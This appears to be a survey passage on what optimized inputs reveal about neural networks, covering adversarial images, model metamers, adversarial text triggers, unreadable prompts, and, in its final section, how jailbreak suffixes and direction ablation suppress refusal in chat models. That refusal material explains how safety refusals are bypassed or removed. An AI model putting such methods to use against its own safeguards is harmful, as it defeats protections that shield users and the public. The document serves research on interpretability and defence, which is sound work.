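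The four classifiers matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures made so that two models would label them differently. The majority answer of the other participants matched a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time, so the pictures were not meaningless to people. The classifiers' average had to be about 50%, because whichever label a person chose, one of the two models was right and the other wrong. The individual scores do show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than its rivals. A model with human-like decision boundaries could have scored about 86%, which would have lowered the others' scores.

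Tests on 17 other robust models do not have this constraint. These models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. More robust models did not agree with people noticeably more often. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training controls a model's answers only near natural images and does not directly determine where the boundaries between categories should lie further away.

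People also disagree with one another. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated handwritten digits near a neural network's boundary between two answers, such as "3" and "7". They used an image generator trained on real digits to keep the images looking natural, and collected 116,715 answers from 246 people. For nearly 80% of the digits, at least four fifths of the answers named one or both of the intended numbers.

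It is unclear how often the digits truly divided people. Each digit received about six answers on average, and the researchers counted it as balanced if the less popular number got at least 10% of them, so a single answer could be enough. The correlation between one network's uncertainty and human disagreement was only 0.08 at first, but rose to 0.74 after further training on people's answers. Searching near a network's boundary is a useful way to find ambiguous pictures, but the boundary alone does not predict which ones people will find ambiguous.

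### Images that a network cannot tell apart

These experiments start with something that changes a network's answer and test whether it affects people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, instead tested whether images that are the same to a network are also the same to people. They used model metamers, made by changing random noise until its activations at one stage of a network matched those of a photograph. In a network that passes information only forward, every later stage then responds to the two images in nearly the same way, and the classifier gives them the same label. If the network discards only information that people also discard, a metamer of a cat should still look like a cat to people.

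A small example shows how this failure differs from adversarial vulnerability. Suppose a network computes a "cat" score of $s + 20t$, where $s$ measures a visible shape and $t$ a faint texture, and answers "cat" if the score is positive. Suppose also that people look only at the shape.

| Image | Shape $s$ | Texture $t$ | Network's score | What a person sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | Cat |
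| Adversarial example | 1 | −0.1 | −1 | Cat |
| Metamer | 0 | 0.15 | 3 | No cat |

The network is excessively sensitive to the change in the adversarial example, which people ignore. It is also excessively invariant, because its response to the metamer stays the same even though the information people need is gone. The network does use shape, however, and the metamer produces the same response only because extra texture makes up for the missing shape. An unrecognizable metamer is therefore evidence that a network can do without a feature, but not that it ignores the feature in ordinary photographs.

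Feather and colleagues asked groups of 20 to 23 people to sort metamers into 16 categories. They first checked that each metamer's activations matched the original's far more closely than those of two random training examples matched each other, and that the network gave both the same label. For all ten ordinary image classifiers in the main tests, people recognized metamers from early stages well, but did worse at later stages and were near chance at the last ones. Many of the late metamers looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did two speech networks whose metamers people had to identify as words. Training on images with altered textures, which makes a classifier depend more on shape, did not make the metamers easier to recognize.

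As with other optimized images, the metamers look noisy partly because the optimization starts from a noisy image. The original photograph produces the same activations, so these networks do not respond only to noise. The metamers show how much an image can vary while still producing those activations, which is consistent with the enormous variety of images that a classifier will label as a cat with high confidence.

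Adversarial training made the metamers much easier to recognize, while training on random perturbations of the same size did not. Penalizing rough images during the search also helped an ordinary network, but less. Even with adversarial training, people recognized late-stage metamers less well than natural images. Among 25 adversarially trained models, robustness was not significantly correlated with how recognizable the metamers were. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, yet people found the metamers of one much more recognizable. Making a network less sensitive to small changes therefore does not guarantee that it keeps the information people need to recognize an image.

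Other networks also mostly failed to recognize the late-stage metamers of an ordinary ResNet-50. Across 219 stages of the image networks, the metamers that people recognized best were also the ones other networks recognized best. Much of what a network ignores thus seems peculiar to that network. Adversarial training made metamers more recognizable to other networks, and Feather and her co-authors take this as a sign that it removes some of these peculiarities.

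If so, an image that has to match several networks should lose less of what matters. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that such metamers can look natural and remain recognizable even for late layers, unlike those made for one network. However, its measure of recognizability compares the classifications of the metamer and the original, so it is not a substitute for testing human observers.

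## Optimized text and what language models read in it

Text has no real equivalent of the perturbation budget, because an attacker can only swap whole tokens and a reader will notice the swap. Some researchers limit the change in other ways, such as adding a single word to each input, but the added word may change the correct answer. Others drop the original text and search for a complete string. The result is often gibberish, and it is hard to tell whether a model responds to some meaning in it or the combination works by chance.

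### Searching over tokens

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. The gradient of the loss gives a rough estimate of what would happen if another token's embedding $e'$ took the place of the current one, $e$:

$$L(e') - L(e) \approx (e' - e)^\top \nabla_e L.$$

A typical search uses these estimates to shortlist replacements, runs the model on some of them, keeps the best one and repeats. Researchers use such searches to weaken a chat model's refusals, look for planted triggers and study what a model responds to. The basic procedure doesn't favor grammatical text, and very few strings of tokens are grammatical, so the results tend to mix word fragments, punctuation and several languages.

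The estimate is accurate only for small changes, but replacing a token may change the embedding a lot. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, tested the estimate on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, while searching for text that strongly activates particular feature directions. Shortlisted replacements with the best estimates were hardly more likely to help than the others, although they accounted for a larger share of the total improvement. Repeated searches from the same starting text also produced different results, with final activations that typically differed by a fifth of the highest activation known from ordinary text. An optimized string is therefore one of many that the search could have returned, and some of its details depend on the path the search happened to take.

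### Triggers that match a dataset's statistics

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for short strings that push a model toward one answer when added to any input in a dataset. Such a trigger can't depend on the quirks of a single example, so it should reveal more about how the model handles inputs in general.

One of their datasets was SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. A model has to judge whether the second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The researchers used the gradients of two models to search for single words to put in front of the hypothesis, and tested the words on a third model as well. The table gives accuracy without a trigger, then the average accuracy with the five best words for each class.

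| Correct answer | First attacked model | Second attacked model | Model not used in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 89.5% → 0.8% | 89.5% → 0.5% | 90.9% → 0.6% |
| Neutral | 84.6% → 3.8% | 79.7% → 16.0% | 83.0% → 19.0% |
| Contradiction | 86.3% → 78.3% | 84.8% → 66.6% | 85.2% → 65.8% |

The word "nobody" made the second model label 99.43% of entailed hypotheses as contradictions. It is unclear whether these labels are errors, because a reader might also take "nobody" as negating the sentence that follows. But "championship" does not negate the sentence, and it also reduced accuracy on entailed hypotheses to below 1% in all three models.

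To find out why the triggers work, Wallace's team measured how strongly each hypothesis word $w$ is associated with each label $\ell$ in the dataset, using pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, \ell) = \log \frac{p(w, \ell)}{p(w)\,p(\ell)}.$$

The score is positive when the word and the label occur together more often than chance would predict. The trigger words had high scores for the labels they induced, and "nobody" had the highest. The team then used high-scoring words as triggers without running the search. Putting "no", "tv" or "naked" in front of entailed hypotheses cut the second model's accuracy to between 1.5% and 3.8%. This is stronger evidence than the match between triggers and high scores alone, because the dataset's statistics predicted which attacks would succeed.

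These words resemble the non-robust features that Ilyas and his co-authors proposed for images, but the regularity exists only in the dataset, since mentioning a TV does not generally make a sentence false. The team also did not measure how much accuracy the models would lose on ordinary examples without these words, so the inference that the models rely on them is reasonable but untested.

Triggers worked poorly on contradictions. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models tend to answer "entailment" when the two sentences share many words. A fixed trigger cannot increase the overlap for every pair, so it could not exploit this shortcut even if every model used it. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a model has no shortcut.

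They also attacked models for SQuAD, a dataset in which a model answers questions by selecting words from a paragraph. The researchers put a wrong answer of their choice, such as "new york", in each trigger and optimized the words around it. With the trigger at the start of every paragraph, the attacked model gave that wrong answer to 31.6% of "why" questions and 44% to 48% of "who", "when" and "where" questions. Changing only "new york" to "los angeles" raised the success rate slightly, from 46.7% to 49.2%. When the team cut each question down to its question word, the triggers succeeded 96% of the time for "why" and every time for the others. The model apparently selects an answer of the right type near certain words and makes little use of the question beyond its question word.

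Word statistics explain these triggers less well. "Because" is the word most strongly associated with the start of an answer to a "why" question, and it appears in the "why" trigger. But "how" appears in a "who" trigger, even though it never occurs within four words before the answer to a "who" question. Triggers built only from strongly associated words did little better than the wrong answer alone.

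Parts of the triggers were also specific to the attacked model. Removing any word made a trigger less effective on that model, but removing certain words raised the success rate on another model from 30.7% to 51.3% for "where" questions. The researchers chose which words to remove by testing on the second model, which may account for some of the gain. Even so, a trigger that exposes a real shortcut can contain words unrelated to that shortcut.

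*Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports triggers that fool text classifiers but still seem natural to people.

### Inputs reduced to nonsense

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, deleted words instead of adding them. They defined the importance of a word $x_i$ as the drop in the model's confidence in its answer $y$ when the word is missing:

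$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i}).$$

They then kept deleting the least important words for as long as the answer stayed the same. SQuAD questions shrank to 2.3 words on average and SNLI hypotheses to 1.5, while the models' confidence fell only slightly. The remaining words were often not the informative ones one would expect. When a question asking what Tesla spent Astor's money on was reduced to the single word "did", the model still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

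People's score on SQuAD questions fell from 80.6 to 31.7 when they saw the reduced inputs, and their accuracy on entailed SNLI pairs fell from 76.4% to 27.7%. They showed little preference between a reduced input and one cut to the same length at random.

In another example, the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and the paragraph gives the practice locations of two teams. The first word removed was "Broncos", the only one that identifies the team, and the model's confidence hardly changed.

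The paragraph remained intact and may favor one answer almost regardless of the question, so the reduction does not show that a model uses "did" to find the answer. Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since ordinary training does not teach a model to be uncertain about nonsensical inputs. When they trained the models further to give uncertain outputs on reduced inputs, accuracy on ordinary SQuAD questions barely changed, from 77.4% to 78.0%, but the average length of the reduced questions grew from 2.3 words to 5.0. The models' confident responses to nonsense had therefore contributed little or nothing to their accuracy, unlike the SNLI trigger words, which do predict labels.

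### Unreadable prompts that imitate readable ones

With models that write text, researchers can compare prompts by the answers they produce. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, start with a readable prompt $p^*$ and collect 100 answers to it from a model. They then search for another prompt $p$ that makes those answers as probable as possible. This amounts to minimizing an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

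$$d_{KL}(p^* \| p) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\left[\log P(d \mid p^*) - \log P(d \mid p)\right],$$

which is zero if the two prompts give every answer $d$ the same probability.

For comparison, Melamed's team asked GPT-4 to guess the prompt from the answers. For "Describe the star formation process", its guess, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", had a divergence of 16.3. The search found a string of word fragments ending in "of stars efect", with a divergence of only 4.4. The team calls such strings evil twins. However, divergence is lower when a prompt reproduces the wording of the answers, which a good paraphrase need not do.

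In tests with 100 prompts on the chat model Vicuna-7B, searches that started from GPT-4's suggestion improved on it 92% of the time, while searches that started from arbitrary tokens beat it only 54% of the time. Many of the best twins are therefore garbled versions of a readable paraphrase.

The twins often worked on other models. The researchers gave the 100 strings they had made with Vicuna-7B to 13 other models, and GPT-4 rated whether each response answered the original prompt. Vicuna-7B got the top rating for 71 of them, Gemini Pro for 75, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku, the lowest, for 36. Quirks of one network's weights therefore can't fully explain why the twins work. But we would also expect this transfer if the models pick out a word such as "stars" from a garbled line, as a person might.

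Melamed and colleagues replaced tokens one at a time with a marker for an unknown word, and this generally changed the answers more for the twins than for the readable prompts. This suggests that the twins don't work through a few recognizable words alone, because replacing the other tokens would then have little effect. Shuffling the tokens had less consistent effects. Twins made for Pythia, Phi-2 and Gemma were less sensitive to shuffling than the readable prompts, those for Mistral were more sensitive, and those for Vicuna showed no clear difference.

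The team also barred about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens because they did not appear in a sample of English text. The twins were still about as close to the originals as before, so the barred tokens are not essential. Penalizing improbable text made the twins more readable but less accurate. The unpenalized version was closer to the original in 70% of comparisons.

### Nonsense that produces a chosen sentence

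In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) instead searched for 20-token prompts that would make a chat model write a chosen text word for word. They took 200 target texts from each of several sources, and the table gives their success rates for three of those sources.

| Model | Wikipedia sentences | News headlines | Sentences from corporate emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% |
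| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 40% | 29% | 20% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 30% | 13% | 13% |

It is not surprising that such prompts exist. With 32,000 tokens to choose from, there are about $10^{90}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens and only $10^{45}$ possible texts of 10 tokens, so there could be an enormous number of prompts for every short text. But the searches succeeded much less often with longer texts. On Vicuna-7B, the success rate was 91% for texts of up to 10 tokens and under 20% for texts of more than 22 tokens. On LLaMA2-7B, the rates were 71% and under 10%. For random strings of tokens, the searches succeeded less than 3% of the time. The prompts seem to steer a model toward text to which it already assigns a relatively high probability. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that a prompt mainly influences the first few tokens of the response, after which each new token depends on those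 before it.

Some of the tokens in the prompts were related to the targets. On average, about two of a prompt's 20 tokens also occurred in its target, although prompts with more shared tokens were not significantly more successful. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", which indicate the source but never occurred in the targets. The prompt for a target describing Porrorchis, a genus of worms, included "family" and "genus Pororno".

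These prompts broke easily. Removing or replacing one token disabled more than 70% of the successful ones, and changing two or more disabled over 90%. Removing all the punctuation disabled 97% of the prompts for LLaMA2. A prompt counted as successful only if the response contained the exact target, so a broken prompt may still have produced something similar.

### Scrambled text that several models can use

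Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, argue that gibberish can contain features that many models share. They take a readable text $S$ and search for a string $x$ from which models can recover it:

$$\arg\max_x \sum_{M} \sum_{t} \log P_M(S \mid x, t).$$

The sums run over two models $M$ (Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B) and several tasks $t$, such as translating the string into ordinary language. The search starts with the words of $S$ in random order, mixed with exclamation marks.

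They then asked models readable questions about the optimized strings. The original texts were short statements about invented companies and people, which a model could not know from training, and 100 easy math problems. The table gives average accuracy.

| Texts and models | Readable text | Starting string | Optimized string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements, two models used in the search | 93% | 48% | 90% |
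| Statements, five other models | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Math problems, two models used in the search | 74% | 16% | 31% |
| Math problems, five other models | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The five other models, which included GPT-4o, did better with the optimized strings than with the starting strings. This is good evidence that the search adds something other models can use, though the search may mostly be repairing damage done by the shuffling. One problem states that "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms". The optimized version is mostly noise, but it still contains her name, the animals and every number. Duan's team acknowledges that original words remain in the strings and that results were much worse without them. When the researchers deleted tokens one at a time, deleting an original token tended to change a model's activations more than deleting an added one.

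For comparison, the researchers also kept the most influential 70% of the tokens in each math problem and inserted random ones. Llama-3-70B solved 28% of these problems, compared with 75% of the optimized ones. The comparison is unfair in at least the example they give, because the shortened version omits the number 14, which is needed to count the arms.

Duan and colleagues also trained base models on 1,000 pairs of scrambled instructions and readable answers. A judge preferred these models' responses to those of models trained on readable instructions 49.7% of the time. The experiment resembles the retraining experiments with images, except that the training answers were correct, and a model can learn a lot from correct answers alone. On a broader set of tests, Gemma-2-9B scored 60.5% after training on either kind of instruction and 58.2% after training on the answers with no instructions.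 The scrambled instructions helped Llama-3-70B more, which scored 74.8% with them and 63.1% with no instructions.

Models trained on scrambled math problems also solved 31.8% of new scrambled problems, compared with 20.6% for models trained on readable ones. Duan's team takes this as a sign that unnatural language contains general patterns. But the same search produced the scrambled training and test problems from similar starting strings, so the models may have learned the quirks of the search.

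### A private vocabulary or a coincidence

If a model has its own vocabulary, an odd string should keep its meaning in other prompts, but if the search has found a coincidence, each token's effect should depend on the exact tokens around it. Giannis Daras and Alex Dimakis found that the prompt "Apoploe vesrreaitais" made the image generator DALL-E 2 draw birds, which seemed to support the idea of a private vocabulary. Raphaël Millière suggested that the model splits words into fragments and that the string resembles Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names of two bird families, which would make it a garbled form of words people already use.

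In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) examined what each token in an optimized prompt does. They made 208 ten-token prompts for the language model Pythia-6.9B, each of which made the model produce a chosen continuation exactly. Deleting about a fifth of the tokens had no effect on the output, probably because the search used a fixed prompt length, but the last token was almost never among those that could be deleted. Most neighboring tokens within the prompts never occur together in the model's training data, but the last token and the start of the continuation occur together about as often as neighboring tokens in natural text.

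They then tried 10,000 common tokens in place of each remaining one. For 76.4% of the remaining tokens, at least one substitute left the output unchanged. Some could be replaced by hundreds of unrelated tokens, others only by a few related ones, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". The median number of substitutes was 15, or 0.15% of those tried. A random replacement will therefore nearly always change the output, even where substitutes exist. This helps explain why the prompts in the other studies broke so easily.

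Replacing a token in the prompt sometimes changed the output in a meaningful way. In one prompt, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". The average effect was modest. When a replacement changed a single word of the output, the new token was closer in meaning to the new output word than to the old output word 59% of the time, compared with 48% for the original token.

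Readable prompts gave similar results. On average, the researchers could delete 61% of the tokens in a Wikipedia passage without changing the continuation, and the last token was again the most important. Rakotonirina and colleagues conclude that optimized prompts work through the same mechanisms as ordinary text.

Shuffling every token in each prompt except the last destroyed nearly all resemblance to the original output, so the output depends on the order of the earlier tokens as well as on which tokens are present.

 

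The evidence so far mostly favors coincidence, though ordinary words play a central part. Recognizable words and fragments supply the topic, the last token leads into the continuation, and the effects of the remaining tokens depend on the exact combination. The best evidence for more than coincidence is that some unreadable prompts transfer between models, but the prompts that transferred usually contained readable words, and Duan's team got much worse results without those words. All these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier.

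### Fluent text that excites a neuron

Researchers can also search for text that excites a neuron or a direction inside a model, as feature visualization does with images. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, add a penalty for improbable text:

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} H\big(m(t_{\le i}),\, t_{i+1}\big).$$

$f(t)$ is the activation that a text $t$ of $n$ tokens produces, and $H$ measures how improbable each token is under the language model $m$, given the tokens before it. A small $\lambda$ gives gibberish with a high activation, and raising $\lambda$ makes the text more fluent but lowers the activation. The best balance varies by case, so the researchers search with eight values of $\lambda$ at once.

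They also used the method to find text that does not contain the word "dog" but makes Pythia-12B predict it next. The table shows how far the score for "dog" exceeded that of the next-best token, along with the text's perplexity, which is higher for less fluent text.

| Lead of "dog" | Perplexity | Optimized text |
|---|---|---|
| −1.58 | 72 | animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a |
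| 0.97 | 91 | animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your |
| 3.59 | 341 | canine not running and shown by 1. >The |

The more fluent texts lead to "dog" through a different cue than the last text does, so the choice of $\lambda$ affects which cue an interpreter sees.

One neuron in the tenth layer responded strongly to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". Optimized text activated it more strongly than any passage in a sample of 500 million tokens, partly by combining several such phrases. But 60 searches from different starting points reached maximum activations from 2.4 to 10.2, and many unrelated texts also produced activations below about 5, so a single search could have missed the pattern.

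Thompson and colleagues also searched for text that strongly activates randomly chosen directions. The text they found produced much higher activations than random text, and higher activations than the best passages in 100 million tokens of ordinary text. When they considered only reasonably fluent results, the ordinary passages produced slightly higher activations. As with CLIP and the string of random letters, a successful search is not evidence that the target is meaningful in the model.

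Fluency may not make optimized text easier to interpret, either. Cardoso and colleagues searched for text that excites directions found by a sparse autoencoder, and three people rated how clearly each result showed the pattern the direction responds to. Adding a fluency penalty to a standard token search lowered the activations without significantly improving the ratings. Without the penalty, texts with higher activations tended to get higher ratings (correlation 0.645), even though the search did not favor readable text.

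The team's own method starts with text to which the model assigns high probability and then swaps tokens. It produced higher activations than the standard search for 70.4% of 486 directions, and raters scored its results highest. The raters also saw a written explanation of each direction and ordinary passages that activate it, so they only had to recognize a known pattern in the optimized text, which is easier than discovering the pattern from that text alone.

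## What optimized prompts reveal about refusal

Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but researchers have found many inputs that make a model comply anyway. Some are unreadable suffixes produced by a token search, and others are fluent rewrites of the request. Researchers can also use these attacks to study refusal, by recording a model's activations on a request it refuses and comparing them with its activations when the attack is applied. The comparison shows what changed, but identifying which changes ended the refusal is harder.

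### Finding and testing a refusal direction

Most of this work builds on a 2024 result by Andy Arditi and colleagues, who looked for a single direction in a model's activations that controls refusal. The method starts with one set of requests that the model refuses and another that it accepts. Researchers record the activations $h(x)$ at one layer and one token, usually near the end of the prompt, and subtract one average from the other:

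$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{refused}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{refused}}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{accepted}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{accepted}}} h(x).$$

They repeat this for many layers and tokens and keep the direction whose removal prevents the most refusals while barely changing the model's output on harmless requests.

Arditi's team ran two tests on 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. In the first, they used direction ablation to delete the activations' component along $r$ at every layer while the models processed harmful requests, and the models stopped refusing them. In the second, they added a multiple of $r$ to the activations at one layer while the models processed harmless requests, and the models refused them. The first test uses ordinary harmful requests, so it provides evidence of reliance on $r$ that an attack alone cannot.

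The subtraction picks up anything that differs on average between the two sets of requests, so removing the resulting direction can affect more than refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, measured this on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Removing the direction from Gemma 2 2B lowered its score from 55.8 to 47.8. They also used gradients to search for a direction that controls refusal without changing answers to harmless requests, and removing this direction lowered the score only to 51.4. Across seven models, the new directions reduced the drop by 40% on average, so part of what the subtraction finds has little to do with refusal.

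### What changes under an optimized suffix

Arditi and colleagues also examined a suffix that stopped a small chat model from refusing. Harmful requests produced much less activation along the refusal direction when the suffix was added. A random suffix of the same length did not have this effect, so the extra text alone cannot explain the drop.

They then looked at the attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information between tokens. These heads attended mostly to the request until the suffix was added, and then mostly to the suffix, so less information about the request reached the end of the prompt, where the model begins its reply.

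This mechanism is plausible, but the analysis covers only one suffix and one model. It gives some support to the account that suffix searches usually reward an affirmative opening to the reply, not a drop along any particular direction. But the suffix also changes many other activations, so the drop could be a side effect of whatever ended the refusal. Researchers could test this by restoring the missing component while leaving the suffix in place and checking whether the model refuses again.

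Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested six kinds of attack, including optimized suffixes, fluent prompts and fixed templates written by people. All six lowered activation along the refusal direction in ordinary chat models, by up to 83%.

### One direction or several

Wollschläger and colleagues challenged the idea that refusal has only one direction. They searched for a set of directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ at right angles to one another such that every combination

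$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

passes both the removal test and the addition test. Geometrically, these combinations form a cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, although the weakest directions in a cone worked less well as its dimension grew. Larger models seemed to support cones of higher dimension.

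A cone can also appear in a model with a single refusal mechanism. Suppose a model refuses when $(a_1 + a_2)/\sqrt{2}$ is greater than 0.9, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are its activations along two perpendicular directions. This score depends only on the activation along the diagonal between them. A harmful request with $a_1 = a_2 = 1$ scores 1.41, and the model refuses. Deleting either component lowers the score to 0.71, and the model complies. A harmless request scores 0, but adding 1.41 along either direction raises the score to 1.00, and the model refuses. Both directions pass the deletion and addition tests, and so does every direction between them.

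Even if two directions are at right angles in one layer, a later layer may compute the second from the first, so removing the first also weakens the second. Wollschläger and his co-authors saw this happen with the standard refusal direction and another at right angles to it. They therefore used a stricter standard, calling two directions representationally independent if removing either one doesn't change how present the other is in any layer, as measured by cosine similarity.

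They found several such directions, and removing each one ended refusals more often than removing a random direction did. Success declined as they searched for more. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more together worked better than removing the standard direction. They take this as evidence that the directions capture different aspects of refusal. That may be right, but independent directions could also be separate inputs to one decision. The imaginary model above would give a similar result, because removing $a_1$ leaves $a_2$ at its old value, and removing both lowers the score further, to zero. The researchers also note that optimizing all their directions toward the same target responses may have limited how different the mechanisms could be.

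Like a search over inputs, a gradient search over directions can find something that changes the output but plays no part in ordinary use. The team tested whether text could affect one of the independent directions by searching for suffixes that produced an affirmative reply and lowered activation along that direction. The suffixes lowered it substantially and ended refusals 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did. Input tokens can therefore affect the direction, but these suffixes were optimized to lower it, and other attacks may not affect it.

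In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal or non-compliance, including responses to requests that lack necessary information and to requests for things the model cannot do. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles.

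Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had much the same effect. As the researchers increased the strength, the model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones at similar rates. The directions differed mainly in how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing details. Their effects on refusal rates may be alike partly because the directions overlap. If all the pairs had a similarity of 0.5, each direction would have a similarity of 0.74 to their average, so adding a large amount of any one would also add a large amount of what they have in common.

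Removing directions separated the kinds of refusal more clearly than the addition test, which on its own would have suggested a single mechanism. Without the direction for safety refusals, models almost stopped refusing on safety grounds, but they still declined about 30% to 50% of the incomplete, ambiguous or unsupported requests. Joad and colleagues suppressed every kind of refusal by removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11. Consistent with this, some sparse autoencoder features were active in many kinds of refusal, and others were specific to a topic or style.

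### Recognizing harm without refusing

A model might stop refusing because it no longer registers a request as harmful, or it might register the harm and comply anyway. The standard refusal direction cannot distinguish these cases, because the requests used to compute it are both harmful and refused.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a direction for harmfulness that is separate from the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction is clearest at the last token of the request, and the refusal direction at the tokens that follow, just before the reply. Adding the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless requests as harmful, while adding the refusal direction tended to make them refuse without changing whether they classified the request as harmful. They also report that some attacks lower the refusal signal while the model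 still encodes the request as harmful, and that a model can refuse a request it internally classifies as harmless.

*HARC* (2026) reports that the relation between the harm and refusal directions varies with depth, and that in Llama 3.1 8B they diverge most in the late layers. The paper suggests that some attacks exploit this gap by suppressing the refusal direction whether or not the harm signal is present.

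A direction computed at the last token of a request needs careful checking, because the token itself strongly affects the activations there. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared harmful and harmless requests that tended to end differently. In 71 of 75 training runs, the last token explained the activation along the harmfulness direction, so the researchers did not use that direction as a comparison for refusal. The direction Zhao's team found is unlikely to reflect only punctuation, since adding it changed how models judged requests. But a high value along such a direction during an attack is weaker evidence that the model still recognizes harm, unless the attacked and unattacked requests end in the same token.

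### Ending a refusal and restoring it

In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether turning refusal on is as simple as turning it off, as it would be if a direction in the model's activations worked like a switch. They ran Qwen2.5-7B twice on each of a set of harmless questions with two possible answers, A and B, once with an instruction to answer and once with an instruction to withhold the answer. The two prompts had the same number of tokens, so the researchers could copy activations from one run into the same position in the other.

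Even when the model refused, a simple linear classifier could read the correct answer from its activations every time. Copying the last token's activations from the answering run into the refusing run made the model give the correct answer every time, although half of the outputs also contained refusal wording. Copying them from the refusing run into the answering run produced no refusals, and the model gave the correct answer half the time, which is chance level for two letters. The model stopped answering only when the researchers copied activations at three positions, and it then refused 84% of the time.

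A control experiment replaced the instruction to refuse with an instruction to give the wrong letter. Copying one position then worked in both directions, so the asymmetry does not come from overriding an instruction in general. But output length might account for some of the difference, since a wrong letter is a single token and a refusal is a whole sentence.

Liu's team also computed the average difference between refusing and answering runs. This direction accounted for 84% to 89% of the total squared difference between the two, depending on the layer. Adding it in Qwen2.5-7B suppressed answers more readily than it produced refusals. In two larger Qwen models, adding or removing the direction had little effect, even though it accounted for just as much of the difference.

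These results differ from those of Arditi's team, who could induce refusals by adding a direction. The tasks also differ, and a model that withholds a harmless answer on instruction may not use the same mechanism to refuse a dangerous request. Liu and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they copied activations between runs on harmful requests, but their most precise measurements come from the artificial task. If the asymmetry is general, an attack that stops a model from refusing may disrupt only one of several things the model needs to refuse.

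### Different attacks, different routes

Coalson and Hong compared how attacks affect several refusal directions at once in a version of Llama 3 8B that they had retrained to resist attacks. In each of ten rounds, they found a direction whose removal ended refusals, removed it along with all the earlier ones, and trained the model to refuse without them. Afterwards, the model answered only 1% of harmful requests when all ten directions were removed, up from 0%.

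The first five directions were two to three times as active on harmful requests as on harmless ones. The table shows how much three kinds of attack lowered this activity and how often each attack succeeded. The researchers optimized these attacks separately for each model.

| Attack | Drop in directions 1 and 2 | Drop in directions 3 to 5 | Success, retrained model | Success, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
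| Suffixes found with gradients | 10–15% | 10–15% | 1.0% | 17.5% |
| Fluent prompts found by evolutionary search | 53–58% | 25–45% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fluent prompts rewritten by another language model | 53–58% | 25–45% | 1.5% | 18.5% |

The suffixes lower all five directions a little, while the fluent prompts mainly lower the first two. Someone who studied only the fluent prompts might conclude that the first two directions matter most, but the suffixes show no such difference.

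These figures describe attacks that nearly always failed against a model built to withstand them. Successful attacks on an ordinary model may have a different pattern. The evolutionary search reduced activity along the first two directions by more than half but never succeeded, so a large drop along a refusal direction is not enough to end refusal in this model. The ten directions also do not fully explain its refusals. The last five were almost inactive on every kind of prompt, and the model still refused with all ten removed. Coalson and Hong suspect that the model refuses partly through nonlinear mechanisms that a search for directions misses.

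In ordinary models, by contrast, removing one direction is usually enough to stop refusal, even if several exist. Coalson and Hong infer that the extra directions do not act as backups. This fits the imaginary two-component model, which refuses only when both components are present.

In *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, Swain and Dutta (2026) used transcoders, separate networks that imitate part of a model's layer with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature may be inactive because nothing in the input activates it or because other active features suppress it. For example, if a request is recast as fiction, features related to stories might suppress one that normally contributes to refusal. Tools that analyze only active features would miss this suppression.

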